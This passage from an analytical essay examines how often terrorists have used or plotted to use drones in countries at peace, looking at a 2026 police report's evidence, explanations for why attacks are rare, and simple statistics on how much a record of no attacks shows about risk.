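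The record since 2017 contains one clear drone attack in a country at peace, in Caracas, and perhaps a second in Pennsylvania. Neither is known to have killed anyone. In the West, police stopped at least five plots between 2024 and mid-2026, in Arizona, Tennessee, Belgium, Queensland and Washington. There were probably others, because the FBI said in 2022 that it was tracking several plots, which it did not name.

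Even among these cases, infrastructure was not the usual target. Leaving out Kuwait, and Queensland, where the target is unknown, four cases involved politicians or crowds and two involved power stations. Accelerationist ideas lay behind both power station cases; Dass reports that they influenced Philippi as well. Accelerationists want society to break down, which gives them an unusually good reason to attack the grid. This supports Ackerman and colleagues' conclusion that ideology strongly affects the choice of target.

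In other cases, attackers wanted a drone to support an attack with a different weapon. The gunman who attacked mosques in Christchurch in 2019 first scouted them with a drone. Someone also used a drone for scouting before one of the two attempts to kill Donald Trump in 2024. In 2025 a member of the Michigan National Guard allegedly did the same while planning a mass shooting at a military base for Islamic State. Indonesian police found a drone when they broke up a plot against the Pope in 2024, and Dass thinks it was probably for surveillance.

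Stray and unexplained drones have disrupted infrastructure in peacetime more than any of these plots did. They closed major London airports in 2018 and 2019 and led many European airports to ground flights in 2025. Paterson and Khalil treat such incidents separately because many have no clear link to an extremist cause. Even so, the forecasters may have paid too much attention to explosions, since a drone can close an airport without carrying a weapon.

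### The police chiefs' warning

In September 2026 the Police Executive Research Forum published *A Clear and Present Danger*, a report for police chiefs on the malicious use of drones. The forum had given a similar warning in *Drones* (2020), whose subtitle included the words "Wake-Up Call". At the 2019 meeting that led to that report, a senior New York police official said that drones kept him up at night. New York's current police commissioner, Jessica Tisch, has said much the same.

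SmarterArticles' blog post *AI Drones and Police Warnings* (2026) examines the new report and its evidence in detail. The Forum drew on a meeting of about 150 police chiefs, federal officials and industry representatives, and on answers from 269 law enforcement agencies. The National Football League counted 2,800 drones in restricted airspace around its stadiums in the 2025 season. New York's police reported about 23,000 illegal drone flights a month. Federal and local authorities seized more than 700 drones near World Cup stadiums and fan events in eleven American cities.

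These are counts of people breaking flight rules. New York bans almost all take-offs and landings without a permit, so someone who flies a drone from a roof to film a birthday party adds to the total. According to the Forum's account of its May meeting, the 23,000 figure was for June and July, when hobbyists probably fly more than in winter.

The Forum acknowledges that it had no reports of anyone arming the drones seized at the World Cup, and that the United States has not had even the kind of small drone attack that has injured people elsewhere. An FBI official, Micheal Torphy, told the meeting that about 99.5 percent of the people the bureau encounters are "careless and clueless". The other 0.5 percent of New York's figure would be about 115 flights a month. None of these was an attack, so most must be something else, such as flights by people who know the rules and ignore them.

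Wexler replies that the threat can be real even though no attack has happened yet, and compares complacency about drones to the "failure of imagination" before the attacks of 11 September 2001. He is right that the lack of attacks does not show that the threat is small, but thousands of harmless flights do not show that it is large either. The police could better argue that one hostile drone would be hard to notice among so many others. That difficulty affects how well they would cope with an attack, not how likely one is.

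Motorola Solutions and its foundation support the series in which the Forum published the report, and the company has a commercial interest in the subject. In August 2026 it finished buying D-Fend Solutions, which makes counter-drone technology, according to Police Magazine's *Motorola Solutions Completes Acquisition of D-Fend Solutions* (2026). This interest is a reason to check whether the figures support the report's conclusion, though it does not make them wrong. They support it only weakly.

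Civil liberties campaigners were already objecting to the way police treat drones. In *Government Playing a Dangerous Game With Drone Cybersecurity*, Stanley (2026), of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), describes a thriving counter-drone business and police who have seized hundreds of drones over alleged breaches of no-fly rules. In a separate article, the ACLU worries that police forces and companies will dominate the skies, while ordinary people face heavy fines when officers decide that their flights are a "threat". These objections to the response don't show that the danger is small, but they do mean that exaggerating it does harm.

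### Why there have been so few attacks

The known plots failed because of police work. In each of the five Western cases, officers made arrests before anyone launched an armed drone. In the United States, this must have been the result of investigation on the ground, because only federal agencies had the authority to stop drones in the air until Congress passed the Safer Skies Act in December 2025. By May 2026 the FBI was still training its fourth class of local officers, with at most sixteen in each class. No attack came during this period, although for almost all of it city police could do little by themselves about an armed drone in flight.

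The size of some plots may also have helped the police. Prosecutors charged eight people in the White House case, and Australian police arrested seven in Queensland. As Berman and Laitin argued about suicide attacks, each extra person in a plot might inform on the others. According to the Institute for Economics & Peace (2026), lone actors in the West are three times more likely than groups to carry out an attack successfully. However, police also caught people who seem to have acted alone, such as the teenager in Arizona.

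The best explanation for why so few people tried is probably that simpler weapons are good enough. Detection cannot explain it. Terrorists killed 57 people in the West in 2025, up from about 15 the year before. Paterson and Khalil wrote in March 2026 that domestic extremists' attempts with drones had so far fallen short, so the killers must have used other means. A person willing to shoot strangers gains little from a small drone, which International Policy Digest expected to kill fewer people. The attackers who used drones to scout and guns to kill may have reached the same conclusion.

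If attacks are limited by the shortage of people willing to die or go to prison, drones should appeal most to would-be attackers who are unwilling to do either, who ought to be far more numerous than those who are willing. If such people do exist in large numbers, few of them have turned to drones. Many may be unwilling to kill, or may lose interest before they have prepared anything. A drone reduces the risk to the attacker, but preparing the attack still takes motivation.

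Experts disagree about how much technical difficulty will limit drone terrorism. A 2019 article in International Policy Digest predicted that it would severely limit attacks by people without a group's support. Dass thinks the obstacles are falling quickly, partly because Islamic State's supporters have published instructions online since 2024. Texas A&M University's *Weaponized commercial drones are creating new challenges for national security efforts* (2026) quotes Dan DeBree, who teaches at the university's school of government, as saying that it is "not that difficult" for an individual to turn a drone into a weapon.

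The plots can't settle this disagreement, because police arrested the suspects before technical problems could stop them. But some suspects had relevant training. One in Belgium was studying cybersecurity, and a British engineering student arrested in 2023 had built a prototype he meant to send to Islamic State fighters abroad. If people with such training are overrepresented among those who try, the task is probably still hard for everyone else.

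Drone attacks may also be rare in countries at peace because attackers tend to copy methods that have worked for others, and no drone attack in such a country has yet worked. Paterson and Khalil point out that Peruvian revolutionaries hijacked an aircraft in 1931 and many other groups later adopted and refined the tactic. Dass sees a resemblance between the Belgian plot and the British student's project, which may be an early sign of imitation. Encouragement alone does not seem to be enough, since Islamic State released posters urging drone attacks on the 2024 Paris Olympics and none took place.

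It may be too early to judge these predictions. All five Western plots came to light in 2024 or later, and extremists have been discussing drone techniques from the war in Ukraine, where Russia's full-scale invasion began only in 2022. *Experts warn of new terrorism threats from AI, drones* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that analysts consider the global jihadist movement too divided to repeat anything as sophisticated as the attacks of 2001, but believe that advanced technologies now pose an equally dangerous threat.

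These explanations lead to different predictions. If drone attacks are rare mainly because simpler weapons are available, they should stay rare until a drone can kill more people than a gun for the same effort. If the main reason is technical difficulty or lack of time, attacks should increase over the next few years. If it is police detection, some plots should eventually escape detection. The plots since 2024 suggest that extremists have become more interested in drones, but five plots in less than three years is still few.

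### How much the absence of attacks can prove

No terrorist drone attack injured anyone in the United States between January 2017, when Romaniuk and Burgers made their forecast, and September 2026, a period of about 9.7 years. A simple calculation shows that this record is weaker evidence of a near-zero risk than it looks.

If attacks happen independently at a constant average rate of r per year, the chance of seeing none in T years is e^(−rT). This chance falls to 5 percent when r × T is about 3. After T years without an attack, the highest rate still reasonably compatible with the record, the 95 percent upper bound, is therefore about 3/T. For 9.7 years, that is about 0.31 attacks a year, or one every three years.

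| True rate | Chance of no attack in 9.7 years | Chance of at least one in the next five years |
|---|---|---|
| One every 33 years (0.03 a year) | 75% | 14% |
| One every ten years (0.1 a year) | 38% | 39% |
| One every three years or so (0.3 a year) | 5% | 78% |
| One a year | Less than 0.01% | 99% |

The clean record practically rules out an attack every year, which is roughly what the most alarming warnings would imply, but it is much less useful for telling lower rates apart. If attacks happened once every ten years on average, a country would still have more than a one-in-three chance of the same record. A government might prepare very differently for that rate than for one attack every 33 years.

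The count for all countries at peace is one, the Caracas attack. The same method then gives an upper bound of 4.7 divided by the number of years, or about 0.5 attacks a year across all these countries. If the Pennsylvania incident also counts, the bound rises to about 0.65. These figures include failed attempts. They are less reliable than the American figure, because no database covers such attacks everywhere and a failed attempt in a small country might attract little notice.

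Police stopped all five plots in the West, but five is too few to show that plots rarely succeed. If each had a 45 percent chance of getting through, there would still be a 5 percent chance that all five failed. At the recent pace of nearly two plots a year, even a one-in-ten chance of success would produce an attack about every five years. The true pace could be higher, because some plotters give up without anyone noticing, or lower, because some of those arrested might never have managed an attack.

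The weakest part of this calculation is its assumption of a constant rate. Amateurs in 2017 had worse drones and less information about how to misuse them than amateurs in 2026, so the early years are weak evidence about the present. If only the period since the start of 2024 is comparable with today, the clean American record covers about 2.7 years and the upper bound more than triples, to 1.1 attacks a year. DeBree describes a cycle of about six months between new drone technology and the countermeasures against it, which would make even that period too long.

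Some changes favour defenders, since police now have more authority to stop drones than they did in 2024. Imitation also makes attacks harder to predict, because one attack can make others more likely. A heavily publicised first success could be followed by several more within months, even if the technology had not changed.
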